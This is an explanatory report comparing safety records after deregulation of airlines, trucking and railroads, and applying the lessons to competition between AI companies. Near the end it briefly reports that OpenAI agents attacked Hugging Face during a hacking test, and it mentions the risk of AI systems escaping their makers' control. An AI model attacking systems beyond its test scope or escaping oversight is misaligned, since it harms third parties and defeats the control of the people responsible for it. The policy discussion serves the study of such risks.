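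Neither set of rates adjusts for the age of the aircraft. Pérez-Granja and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of being a low-cost airline, but their model compares each airline only with its own record, so airlines that were low-cost throughout add no information about that effect. The margin of error was also dozens of times larger than the estimate. Their data show no deaths at low-cost airlines, so the 1996 ValuJet crash is either missing or counted in the other group.

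### Europe after 1993

The European Union opened its airline market in stages, and the main reform took effect in January 1993. An airline licensed in one member country could then set its own fares and fly almost any route between member countries. From 1997 it could also fly domestic routes in other member countries. Like the United States, Europe kept regulating safety, and it gradually replaced national rules with common ones. The EU created a joint safety agency in 2002.

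Ryanair and easyJet grew into two of Europe's largest airlines, and low-cost airlines now carry more passengers within Europe than network airlines do, according to IATA's *One size does not fit all*. *At what price* (2015), an article in the Australian regulator's magazine, Flight Safety Australia, noted that neither Ryanair nor easyJet had ever killed or seriously harmed a passenger. Neither had had a fatal crash by the end of 2025.

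Ryanair and easyJet have had no fatal crashes in very roughly 25 million flights between them, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In the richest countries, the risk of dying on a random flight was about 1 in 25 million in 2008–14, according to Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*. If every fatal crash killed everyone aboard, two airlines with that risk would have a 37 percent chance of no fatal crashes in 25 million flights. The chance would be 14 percent at twice the risk and 5 percent at three times the risk. The record makes it unlikely that Ryanair and easyJet are three times as dangerous as other airlines in rich countries, but they could be somewhat more or less safe.

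In Barnett's figures for the traditional First World, which includes Western Europe and the United States, risk did not rise after Europe opened its market. The chance of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 4 million in the 1980s to 1 in 6 million in the 1990s, and later to 1 in 25 million. Most of the 422 passenger deaths in 2008–14 came from the crashes of a Spanair flight in Madrid in 2008 and an Air France flight over the Atlantic in 2009, and neither airline was low-cost.

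The worst crash of a European low-cost airline came in March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden a mental illness deliberately flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Lufthansa, a full-service airline, owned Germanwings and had trained the co-pilot.

### New aircraft and busy crews

A low-cost airline usually buys many aircraft of one type, so its pilots and mechanics only have to learn that type and it needs fewer kinds of spare parts. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR lists newer aircraft and simpler maintenance among the reasons budget airlines are arguably safer than their rivals. Newer designs crash less often, but full-service airlines can buy them too. Uniform training plausibly improves safety, but the accident studies have not measured its effect.

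Working aircraft and crews harder could make low-cost airlines less safe. West Hawaii Today's *Here's why budget airlines aren't less safe* (2016), an opinion piece, argues that budget pilots make more takeoffs and landings a day, and that 61 percent of fatal accidents happen in those phases. This raises a pilot's risk over a working day. A passenger takes off and lands once per flight on any airline, so the passenger's risk rises only if the schedule leaves the crew tired or rushed. The article suggests that budget crews do make more mistakes, but that warning systems catch them. Accident rates can't confirm this, because they would look the same if crews made no extra mistakes.

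Pilots' contracts are also a worry in Europe, where some airlines hire pilots through agencies or as self-employed contractors. A pilot who is paid only for the hours flown has a reason not to report sick or tired. A Ghent University survey published in 2015 found that about one in six European pilots had such an arrangement, and that most of the self-employed ones flew for low-cost airlines. In a London School of Economics survey of more than 7,000 European pilots, published in 2016, those at low-cost airlines and those on insecure contracts had a poorer opinion of their airline's safety culture than other pilots did. The survey measured opinions, and these concerns have not yet shown up in the crash record of Europe's large low-cost airlines.

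Fear of losing income can matter even in a secure job. French investigators of the Germanwings crash thought the co-pilot had probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance against that loss.

Inexperience is more clearly linked to crashes, though the evidence is American. Amy Fraher, who studies organisations at the University of Birmingham, examined the ten pilots in five fatal US crashes involving pilot error in the decade after September 2001. Half had flown less than 1,000 hours in the type of aircraft that crashed. Four of the five crashes were at regional airlines, which she calls the low-cost part of the industry. Measuring the risk would also require knowing how many other pilots were equally inexperienced.

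### Indonesia

Indonesia made it much easier to start an airline around 2000. Lion Air began flying in 2000 and Adam Air in 2003, and cheap fares made traffic grow rapidly. In 2004, a Lion Air jet ran off the runway at Solo, killing 25 people. In 2005, a jet operated by Mandala, an airline founded in 1969, crashed in Medan, killing 100 people aboard and dozens on the ground.

On January 1, 2007, an Adam Air Boeing 737 crashed into the sea with 102 people aboard. Investigators found that the pilots lost control because they were preoccupied with a navigation system fault. The airline had recorded the fault repeatedly but failed to fix it. Two months later, a jet belonging to Garuda, the state-owned full-service airline, landed far too fast at Yogyakarta after its captain ignored repeated warnings, and 21 people died.

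In April 2007 the FAA ruled that Indonesia's regulator did not meet international standards. In July the EU banned every Indonesian airline from its airspace. The ban had little direct effect, because no Indonesian airline was then flying to Europe, but it embarrassed the government. It applied to Garuda as well as Adam Air, because the EU's main complaint was that the regulator could not ensure that any Indonesian airline was safe. Indonesia closed Adam Air in 2008.

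The EU lifted its ban on Indonesian airlines gradually, as each airline and its regulator satisfied European officials. Garuda and three others came off the list in 2009, the low-cost Indonesia AirAsia in 2010, and Lion Air in 2016. The EU removed the remaining airlines from the list in June 2018, after international auditors reported better regulation and European experts visited.

Indonesian low-cost airlines continued to have fatal crashes. An Indonesia AirAsia jet crashed in December 2014, killing 162 people, after the crew mishandled a recurring fault that mechanics had not fixed. In October 2018, four months after the ban ended, a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down. An airline reviewer quoted in The National said that Lion Air lacked optional software that compares the captain's and co-pilot's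 sensors. Lion Air had also let the aircraft fly again after a similar emergency the day before. But Boeing's design was a large part of the cause, since Ethiopian Airlines, a full-service airline, lost a 737 Max the same way five months after the Lion Air crash.

Indonesia is the critics' strongest example, because new airlines there grew faster than the government could supervise them. It is harder to show that liberalisation made each flight riskier. More flights would bring more crashes even if the crash rate stayed the same, and the country's deadliest crash, which killed 234 people on a Garuda flight in 1997, came before the new airlines.

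### How much depends on the country?

Arnold Barnett has sorted countries into three groups and measured passengers' risk of death in each. The table combines figures from INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010), Barnett's later slides, and MIT's description of his work with Jan Reig Torra. The last figure in the bottom row is calculated from Barnett and Reig Torra's finding that the third group had 36.5 times the risk of the first.

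| Group | 2000–07, per flight | 2008–17, per flight | 2008–17, per boarding | 2018–22, per boarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 80 million |
| Second | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 80 million |
| Third | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

Risk per boarding is lower than risk per flight because aircraft in fatal crashes carried fewer passengers than average (62 compared with 102 in 2008–17). In 2018–22, the first group includes the United States, the EU, China and Japan, and the second includes India, Brazil, South Korea and Malaysia. The third contains all other countries, including Indonesia.

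All three groups have low-cost airlines, but where an airline is based matters much more for safety than whether it is low-cost. Even if low-cost airlines in the first group were twice as risky as the group's average, their passengers would face a risk of about 1 in 40 million, one-eighteenth of the average in the third group.

That doesn't prove that regulators make the difference. Barnett and Reig Torra grouped countries by their safety records, so some of the gap between groups comes from the grouping itself. Barnett had earlier moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group after seeing how few deaths they had. Richer countries also have better airports, radar and weather forecasts. Khadivar and colleagues found fewer accidents in countries with stricter regulation and stronger law enforcement, after allowing for the airlines' finances, but also in countries with better aviation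 infrastructure. These advantages tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Airlines that share a route give a better comparison. On flights between First World cities and cities elsewhere in 2000–14, Barnett found a death risk of 1 in 2 million on First World airlines and 1 in 2.5 million on the others. The First World airlines' usual advantage disappeared on these routes. One explanation is that the risk lies partly in the airports and airspace. Another is that a poorer country's best airlines fly abroad, partly because measures like the EU ban keep out the worst.

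### Jeju Air and the latest figures

On December 29, 2024, a Boeing 737 flown by Jeju Air, a South Korean low-cost airline, landed at Muan without its wheels down and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway. The structure supported a landing aid and was the airport's responsibility. The crash killed 179 people, more than the 153 passengers who died in the first two groups of countries together in 2018–22. Investigators found bird remains in both engines. A month later an Air Busan jet caught fire before takeoff, and everyone escaped. The Korea Times' *Fear of flying grows after 2 air accidents in a month* (2025) reported that travellers were cancelling trips or switching to full-service airlines.

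Although neither accident has been traced to rushed maintenance, the two drew attention to how heavily South Korea's low-cost airlines use their aircraft. According to The Asia Business Daily's *One Month After Jeju Air Disaster, Air Busan Fire*, the Air Busan jet had made 17 flights in the 48 hours before the fire. The transport ministry told the country's nine low-cost airlines to fly their aircraft less so that mechanics had enough time. The newspaper reported in a separate column that Jeju Air offered the largest cut, 9 percent, while some airlines proposed no change.

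The deadliest crash of 2025 was that of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad in June, and Air India is a full-service airline in the same group of countries. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (Learmount, 2026) gives FlightGlobal's count for the year as 11 fatal accidents and 420 deaths, with over half of the deaths in that crash. After the Jeju Air and Air India crashes, the second group is unlikely to match the first when Barnett's figures are next updated.

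IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026) compares airlines by whether they have passed its safety audit. Audited airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and the rest had 2.55. IATA members, which must pass the audit, had 0.72, and non-members had 3.09. Lion Air and Jeju Air are members, while Ryanair, easyJet and Wizz Air, another large European low-cost airline, are not. Well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so the gap does not show how much safer the audit makes an airline.

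## Did deregulated trucks and railroads become less safe after 1980?

Accident rates fell in both industries after Congress deregulated them in 1980. Train collisions and derailments per train-mile dropped by three-quarters between 1978 and the mid-1990s, and fatal crashes per truck-mile also fell. Researchers disagree about how much deregulation contributed to either improvement. Comparing the two industries is useful because deregulation made railroads richer and trucking firms poorer.

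### What Congress freed in trucking

From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) decided which trucking firms could carry freight between states, what they could carry and by which routes. Firms agreed on rates with one another through "rate bureaus" and then asked the ICC to approve them. Some firms had to send their trucks through designated "gateway" cities, even when those cities were out of the way.

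The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed most limits on entry, routes and types of freight, according to the Cato Institute's *Railroad Performance Under Staggers Act*. It also let firms raise or lower a rate by 10 percent a year without asking the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*. Mabley and Strack note in *Deregulation* that the ICC could still restrict entry and regulate prices, but its commissioners chose to use those powers lightly. The ICC had begun loosening its rules in 1975, and trucking within states was not fully deregulated until 1995, so 1980, like 1978 for airlines, is not a clean dividing line.

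The number of trucking firms with ICC licences rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 36,948 in 1986, according to Alexander (1992) in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*. This lowered rates, profits and wages, according to Moses and Savage (1988) in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*. Rates for contract haulage fell by 4 percent a year after inflation between 1980 and 1984, three times as fast as in the previous three years. The average operating margin of the 20 largest firms shrank from 6 percent in 1980 to 3.6 percent in 1985. Real wages fell by about 14 percent over the same five years, after rising slightly in the 1970s.

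### Did trucks crash more?

Moses and Savage report 0.064 fatal accidents per million truck-miles in 1978 and 0.054 in 1983–85, a fall of about 15 percent. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, found that over the longer run the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed about the same while truck-miles doubled. The fatal crash rate for trucks also seems to have fallen faster than the rate for all vehicles. Brock Adams, a former Secretary of Transportation, claimed that truck accidents had increased because competition was forcing firms to cut safety spending, but accidents can also increase simply because trucks drive more.

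Data on less serious accidents are poor. Firms reported their own accidents and had a reason to leave some out. For years they had to report any accident that caused at least $2,000 of damage, so inflation kept adding minor ones to the count. After correcting for this, government researchers found that accidents per mile fell by about 30 percent between 1978 and 1985.

Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argued that earlier studies had considered only whether lower rates reduced firms' spending on safety. Deregulation also changed how many miles trucks drove and which roads they used. Without the gateway rules, firms moved traffic to interstate highways. Moses and Savage cite a finding that rural roads other than interstates had 37 percent of truck travel but 54 percent of truck deaths, so a mile there was about twice as deadly as a mile elsewhere.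 Using accident data from California, Traynor and McCarthy concluded that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and might have made them safer.

Alexander tested whether this held across the country by pooling data from the states, which let him allow for lasting differences between them. According to Dammen's *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics* (2005), Alexander found lower rates of death and injury but no change in the overall accident rate. He had suggested that deregulation could improve safety because drivers accept a dangerous job partly for the pay, so a firm that cuts wages may have to offer better equipment or training to keep them. But seat belts and better emergency care, which were unrelated to the 1980 Act, would also make crashes less deadly without preventing them.

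Other studies are less favourable to deregulation. Dammen reports that Daicoff (1988) found safety kept improving after deregulation, but more slowly than before. Dammen's review of the literature cautiously concludes that deregulation had little or no effect on truck safety.

### Lower pay and tired drivers

Lower pay could cause crashes by attracting worse drivers or by making drivers work longer. A driver whose pay per mile falls by 14 percent has to drive 16 percent farther to earn the same income. Research presented at Moses and Savage's 1987 conference suggested that the quality of new drivers was falling as their wages fell behind those in other industries. Dammen also cites Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara, who found that firms with higher driver turnover had significantly more crashes.

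The evidence on driving hours is mixed. Kaneko and Jovanis (1992) found that the risk of an accident rises the longer a driver has been driving, and that some driving patterns over several days sharply raise the risk on the eighth day. Moses and Savage (1994) found that firms that obeyed the federal limits on driving hours had better safety records. But Corsi, Fanara and Roberts (1984) found that firms that broke the limits had fewer accidents, although firms that broke other safety rules had more. One possible reason is that firms with good drivers let them work longer.

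In a survey reported at the 1987 conference, truck drivers tended to agree that economic pressure had made them adopt less safe practices since 1980. Moses and Savage distrusted the result because it relied on memories from six years earlier, and because drivers whose pay had fallen had reason to dislike deregulation. Drivers had also complained of similar pressures in a 1970 survey, when the ICC still controlled rates.

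### New firms and thin margins

Corsi and Fanara found that trucking firms that entered the industry between 1980 and 1984 had accident rates 27 to 33 percent above the average for established firms, and that the newest firms' rates were nearly 70 percent above it. New firms improved quickly. In 1985, firms founded that year had 0.246 accidents per million miles, compared with 0.167 for firms founded in 1980–81. GAO found a different pattern at new airlines, whose incident rates were not highest in their first year.

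Firms short of money also seem to have been less safe. Firms close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety, and Bruning (1987) estimated that a 10 percent improvement in a firm's return on investment lowered its accident rate by 3 percent. Beard (1992) found that inspectors were less likely to order a more profitable firm's trucks off the road. These results resemble those for small and medium-sized airlines.

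Such effects could still be too small to show up in national figures. If new firms drove a fifth of all truck-miles and had accident rates 30 percent higher than other firms', they would raise the national rate by about 6 percent. The largest firms' margins fell by 40 percent, and if returns on investment fell in proportion, Bruning's estimate implies about 12 percent more accidents. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that truck safety could have improved faster than it did.

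### The safety rules of the 1980s

Congress tightened truck safety rules after deregulation. Acts passed in 1982, 1984 and 1986 raised vehicle standards, paid for safety audits and roadside inspections, and introduced a national commercial driver's licence. Before that, drivers could hold licences from several states, so one who lost a licence in one state could keep driving with a licence from another. Many states also had to make their driving tests much harder. In 1986 the government increased funding enough for almost ten times as many roadside inspections.

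These laws make a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret, because the later figures combine any harm from deregulation with any benefit from the new rules. The two policies are also hard to separate because fear of deregulation's effects was one reason for the rules. The comparison can show that deregulation and stricter safety rules together did not make trucks more dangerous, but not what would have happened if Congress had deregulated prices without changing the safety rules.

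### What Congress freed on the railroads

Railroads were in trouble long before 1980. The ICC made them publish standard prices, barred private contracts with customers, and often made them keep running branch lines that lost money. Trucks took much of their best traffic. By about 1970 the Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, was bankrupt. Railroads put off track repairs to save money while introducing heavier cars, and broken rails caused more and more derailments. The rate of accidents caused by bad track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978.

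In 1983 Devra Golbe, who later found no clear link between airlines' profits and crashes, studied railroads in the 1960s. Among those losing money, railroads with smaller losses had fewer accidents, but extra profit generally made no difference among profitable ones. This fits the theory that owners with little left to lose take more risks, though only 9 to 16 of the railroads lost money in any year.

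The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts, and more easily sell or abandon unprofitable lines. The ICC could still review prices for freight such as coal, where customers often had no alternative to rail. By 1999 the railroads' trade association estimated that average rates had fallen more than 50 percent since 1980, after inflation. Profits still rose because costs fell further. Railroads dropped unprofitable lines and cut average train crews from four to two, and employment at the large freight railroads fell by 62 percent between 1976 and 1996. Brookings' *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* later concluded that the Act had achieved its main goal of putting the industry on a sounder financial footing.

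In 1985 railroads invested about four and a half times as much in track as they had in 1975. Track-caused accidents fell from the late 1970s, and by 2003 Savage put their rate at a quarter of the 1978 peak.

Railroad workers also became safer. In *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, Savage (2004) compared injuries from 1973 to 2001 with those in manufacturing, using it as a control group, which most deregulation studies lack. Railroads had the lowest injury rate of the four industries he examined in 1973, lost that position as their finances collapsed, and regained it by the mid-1990s. Injury rates in trucking and aviation hardly changed, and he found no sign that deregulation affected either.

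### Money, inspectors or better operations?

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, credits its own inspectors with much of the improvement. Congress gave the agency broad powers in 1970, but it did not put many inspectors on the tracks until later in the decade. Inspections rose sharply from 1978, the year track-caused accidents peaked. Much of the fall in those accidents came before track investment began to surge in 1982. The railroads reply that accidents kept rising for years after the FRA wrote its track standards in the early 1970s.

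The timing supports the FRA's account of the first few years, but railroads also had other help. Track spending was already rising slowly from 1976, and a law passed that year provided more than $4 billion in subsidies and loan guarantees. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, investment and inspections rose together so closely that Savage thinks statistical analysis can hardly separate their effects. The FRA told Congress in 1995 that deregulation had given railroads the money to respond to its demands, which would make both sides partly right.

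Railroads also reduced switching, the sorting of cars between trains, from 30 percent of train-miles in the mid-1970s to about 11 percent. About 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards and sidings. The accident rate fell by three-quarters. By a rough calculation, less switching alone could have cut it by between a quarter and a half, depending on whether those accident shares describe the 1970s or later years.

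Two statistical studies support the railroads' side. Clarke and Loeb (2005) found that the Staggers Act had not added to deaths and that spending on safety reduced them. Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, compared safety regulation with economic regulation and found that safety rules were most closely associated with improvement when economic regulation still weakened railroads' incentives to operate safely. Neither kind of regulation explains the whole record. Deaths at road crossings fell partly because the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of new lights and gates.

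Railroad safety has continued to improve, according to the Association of American Railroads, a trade group. Its *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* uses federal figures to show that the train accident rate fell by 14 percent in 2025, to about 40 percent below its 2005 level. Accidents caused by human error fell by almost 20 percent. Progressive Railroading (2026) reported that incidents at road crossings hardly changed.

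### Fewer workers and longer trains

Critics of today's railroads worry more about staffing than about track. Unions have long argued that small crews are dangerous, while railroads say new technology has made some jobs unnecessary. After Union Pacific took over the Southern Pacific in the 1990s, the merged railroad had three fatal accidents in seven months, which killed seven employees. The FRA blamed understaffing, fatigue, poor dispatching and too little supervision. Across the industry, the train accident rate had been roughly flat from 1985 to 1993, and human error had become the leading cause.

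The dispute revived in February 2023, when a Norfolk Southern train of about 150 cars carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Unions pointed to longer trains and shrinking staff. But the NTSB traced the derailment to an overheated wheel bearing, and the train had three crew members, so the accident provides little evidence about the risks of small crews. In 2024 the FRA required at least two people on most trains.

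### Freight that moved to the roads

Trains kill fewer people than trucks for the same amount of freight, so deregulation could have caused deaths by moving freight to trucks. Kenneth Boyer (1989) estimated that this shift caused at least 30 extra deaths a year, and perhaps 230. Paul Jovanis objected that Boyer had overstated the extra truck-miles by treating trucks and trains as equally competitive at every distance, although trucks have the advantage on short hauls. The shift probably did not last. Railroads' share of intercity freight rose from 35 percent in 1978 to more than 40 percent by the late 1990s.

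### Airlines, railroads and British nuclear power

For *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that became a book in 2003, V. M. Bier of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues looked for lessons for American nuclear power in US aviation, US railroads and British nuclear power, which Britain had opened to competition and partly privatised. They reviewed research and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives in these industries. They left out trucking because it is less centralised and uses simpler technology.

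Bier's team concluded that economic deregulation "need not be incompatible with a reasonable safety record", but they found safety problems in all three industries they studied. In more than one of them, the problems followed mergers, job cuts and heavier use of contractors. In Britain, job cuts left nuclear operators with too little in-house experience, and regulators responded with a new licence condition. Subsidies had protected the operators' finances, so the pressure to cut costs could have been worse. British inspectors had also hired extra staff before deregulation there, whereas the FAA was losing staff when airline deregulation began.

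Bier's team thought deregulation was least likely to harm the parts of safety that also keep a business running. A derailment blocks a line and delays other trains, so a railroad with money has good reason to repair its track. Overworking staff, by contrast, may save money for years before anything goes wrong. The team's worries about American nuclear plants have not come true so far. A nuclear plant loses sales when an incident forces it to shut down, so it also has a financial reason to avoid incidents. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, studied plants that began selling electricity in competitive markets from the late 1990s and found that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

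### When does deregulation harm safety?

| After deregulation | Airlines | Trucking | Railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms | Large jet airlines more than doubled by 1985 | Licensed firms doubled by 1986 | Hundreds of small railroads, mostly on lines the large ones gave up |
| Profits | Unstable, with many bankruptcies | Fell at the largest firms | Rose |
| Safety inspection | Fell behind until the mid-1980s | Expanded from 1982 | Expanded from 1978 |
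| Accidents | Fatal accidents became rarer, but the total rate stopped falling | Fatal crash rate fell | Collisions and derailments fell by three-quarters |

Railroads are the best evidence that financial health affects safety, because their safety worsened as they ran out of money and improved as they recovered. ICC rules, including price controls, helped bankrupt the railroads, so regulation does not necessarily protect profits, or safety through them. Trucking shows that falling profits need not raise the overall accident rate when roads and safety rules are improving.

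A carrier's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on who bears the losses. A truck crash often kills people in a car, who are not the trucking firm's customers, and it rarely makes the news outside the area where it happened. Moses and Savage proposed a public computer file of each firm's crashes and safety violations so that shippers could avoid dangerous firms. Small railroads face stronger pressure from the companies they deal with, because a large railroad can repair a small one's unsafe cars and send it the bill. Small railroads could also hire experienced workers whom the large ones had laid off. In 1994–96, small railroads had twice the collision rate and four times the derailment rate of larger ones, but they did more of the risky switching work and had taken over neglected track.

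Experience in the three industries therefore suggests that deregulation is most likely to harm safety when it brings in many inexperienced firms, cuts profits, and leaves inspectors with more firms than they can monitor. US airlines came closest to this combination in the early 1980s, but they still had staff and aircraft from the regulated years, and their accident rates did not rise.

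## What does the airline record suggest about competition between AI companies?

The airline record suggests that AI companies could compete hard without becoming less safe if they worked under the conditions airlines did, but in late 2026 they mostly don't. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get approval before releasing a new AI model, and a model that goes wrong can harm people who never bought anything from its maker.

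Congress lifted economic controls on airlines that already had strict safety rules, whereas AI companies have always set their own prices, and governments are only now deciding which safety rules to add. The airline studies therefore can't show what removing economic controls would do to AI. They are more useful for working out when competing firms maintain or lower their safety standards.

### Earlier comparisons with aviation

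For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt interviewed practitioners to find out whether aviation companies were rushing AI into use, as many people feared companies would. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that they used AI for route planning, decision support and predicting when parts would need repair, but did not give it control of the aircraft. Hunt found a gentle "race to the top" on safety and little evidence that competition would overwhelm it.

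He had several explanations. Mistakes in aviation are extremely expensive, and companies preferred to wait for regulators to set standards. Certification takes so long that firms short of cash struggle to pay for it. The industry also discourages competition on safety. Airbus withdrew an advertisement hinting that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's after airlines objected strongly.

But the companies Hunt studied already answered to aviation regulators. He found that firms under strict safety rules adopt AI cautiously, which is weak evidence of how AI developers behave without such rules.

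Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. Gupta's summary cites them as proof that the market and the courts punish failure severely, through fines, lost contracts and a damaged reputation. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud for withholding information about the aircraft's software from regulators, though a judge later rejected the deal. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) uses the case to warn that profit can easily override safety at AI companies, whose executives also have their personal legacies at stake. Both lessons can be true, because Boeing was punished severely but the prospect of punishment had not prevented the crashes.

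Other writers admire the way aviation learns from failure. In *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) describes how aviation's institutions turn one operator's accident into mandatory changes for all the others, and wants the same for driverless cars. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) recommends aviation's practices of sharing data and letting staff file anonymous reports without fear of punishment. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* looks to aviation for ways to regulate AI in health care. These proposals leave open whether competing AI companies would agree to share what they know.

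### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

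Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, or in other words if the leader's s is above Δ ÷ e. To stay in front, the leader therefore chooses:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. If losing is only a quarter as bad (e = 0.25), the same leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also increase the danger, as can better information about who is ahead.

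The race model assumes that the winner takes everything, but an airline that trains its pilots longer can still sell tickets next year. So far AI has looked more like the airline market, with several companies repeatedly overtaking one another and all of them earning revenue. It could come to resemble the race model if AI systems take over the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

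*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treats safety as a cooperation problem, in which competition may lead each company to spend too little on safety even when all would be better off spending more. In their account, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if the others back out, gain little by backing out themselves, and would all suffer badly if everyone backed out.

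In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing the same problem. It warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development.

### Is there a licence before operation?

None of these sources examines whether AI companies meet the conditions that accompanied safe competition between airlines, so the comparison below is an inference from the airline evidence.

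AI companies in the United States and the EU need nothing like an airline's FAA certificate or fitness test:

| Law or agreement | What developers of the most capable models must do | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents | No |
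| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo safety audits | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish safety plans, report incidents | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Accept internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | No, and the accord is voluntary |

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government experts to examine models before their release. In September he signed the accord with six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee these measures. The accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law.

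The auditors are the accord's closest equivalent to FAA inspectors, but there is no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could pass an audit while meeting very different standards. California has begun to address this with laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles.

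Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants oversight much closer to the FAA's. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside experts test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

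A licence for releasing a model would still miss some of the danger, because an AI model can do damage while its maker is still testing it, whereas an aircraft can't harm passengers until an airline flies it. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Amodei's later proposals therefore include risk assessments before companies train powerful models or use them internally. An AI regulator would also need enough staff to keep up with new models, and the FAA did not have enough to keep up with the new airlines after 1978.

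### Who investigates failures?

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. After the Hugging Face attack, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. Publishing it was unusually open, but METR depends on a company's cooperation, and no regulator can turn its conclusions into rules for the whole industry. Amodei urged every leading AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it, but companies don't have to follow his advice.

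Incident-reporting laws fill part of the gap. California's law requires developers to report critical incidents to a state office, so officials learn of them even if the public does not. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify safety claims or decide who is liable for harm. They propose detailed safety records modelled partly on those for nuclear power and aviation software.

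Placing outside evaluators permanently inside the companies could help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. OpenAI made the same commitment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

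### Do failures cost the company, and will insurers notice?

After a crash, people know within hours which airline was flying. Harm from AI can be harder to trace. A criminal may use several models to plan a cyberattack, and the victim may never find out which ones. Even when the company is known, the cost to it may be small. Amodei writes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so OpenAI had little to pay for.

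The airline evidence gives no strong reason to rely on investors and customers to punish unsafe AI companies, because investors and passengers reacted only mildly to most crashes. Investors reacted more strongly when the FAA grounded the DC-10, but US regulators have no routine power to order an AI model out of use.

Insurance is at best a modest check on individual airlines, and it would be a weaker check on the worst AI failures. An insurer can use decades of flight data to estimate the chance of a crash, but it has no comparable data on AI systems escaping their makers' control.

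Courts could still make careless companies pay damages. Amodei wants Congress to keep existing liability law alongside new rules, so that a company that followed the rules could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability is not enough by itself. One reason is that owners can lose only their stake in the company, however much damage it does.

### Is the technology settled?

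Airlines changed their fleets slowly, so the FAA was regulating jets it knew well, but AI companies replace their models within months. Amodei says that in four years AI systems went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026.

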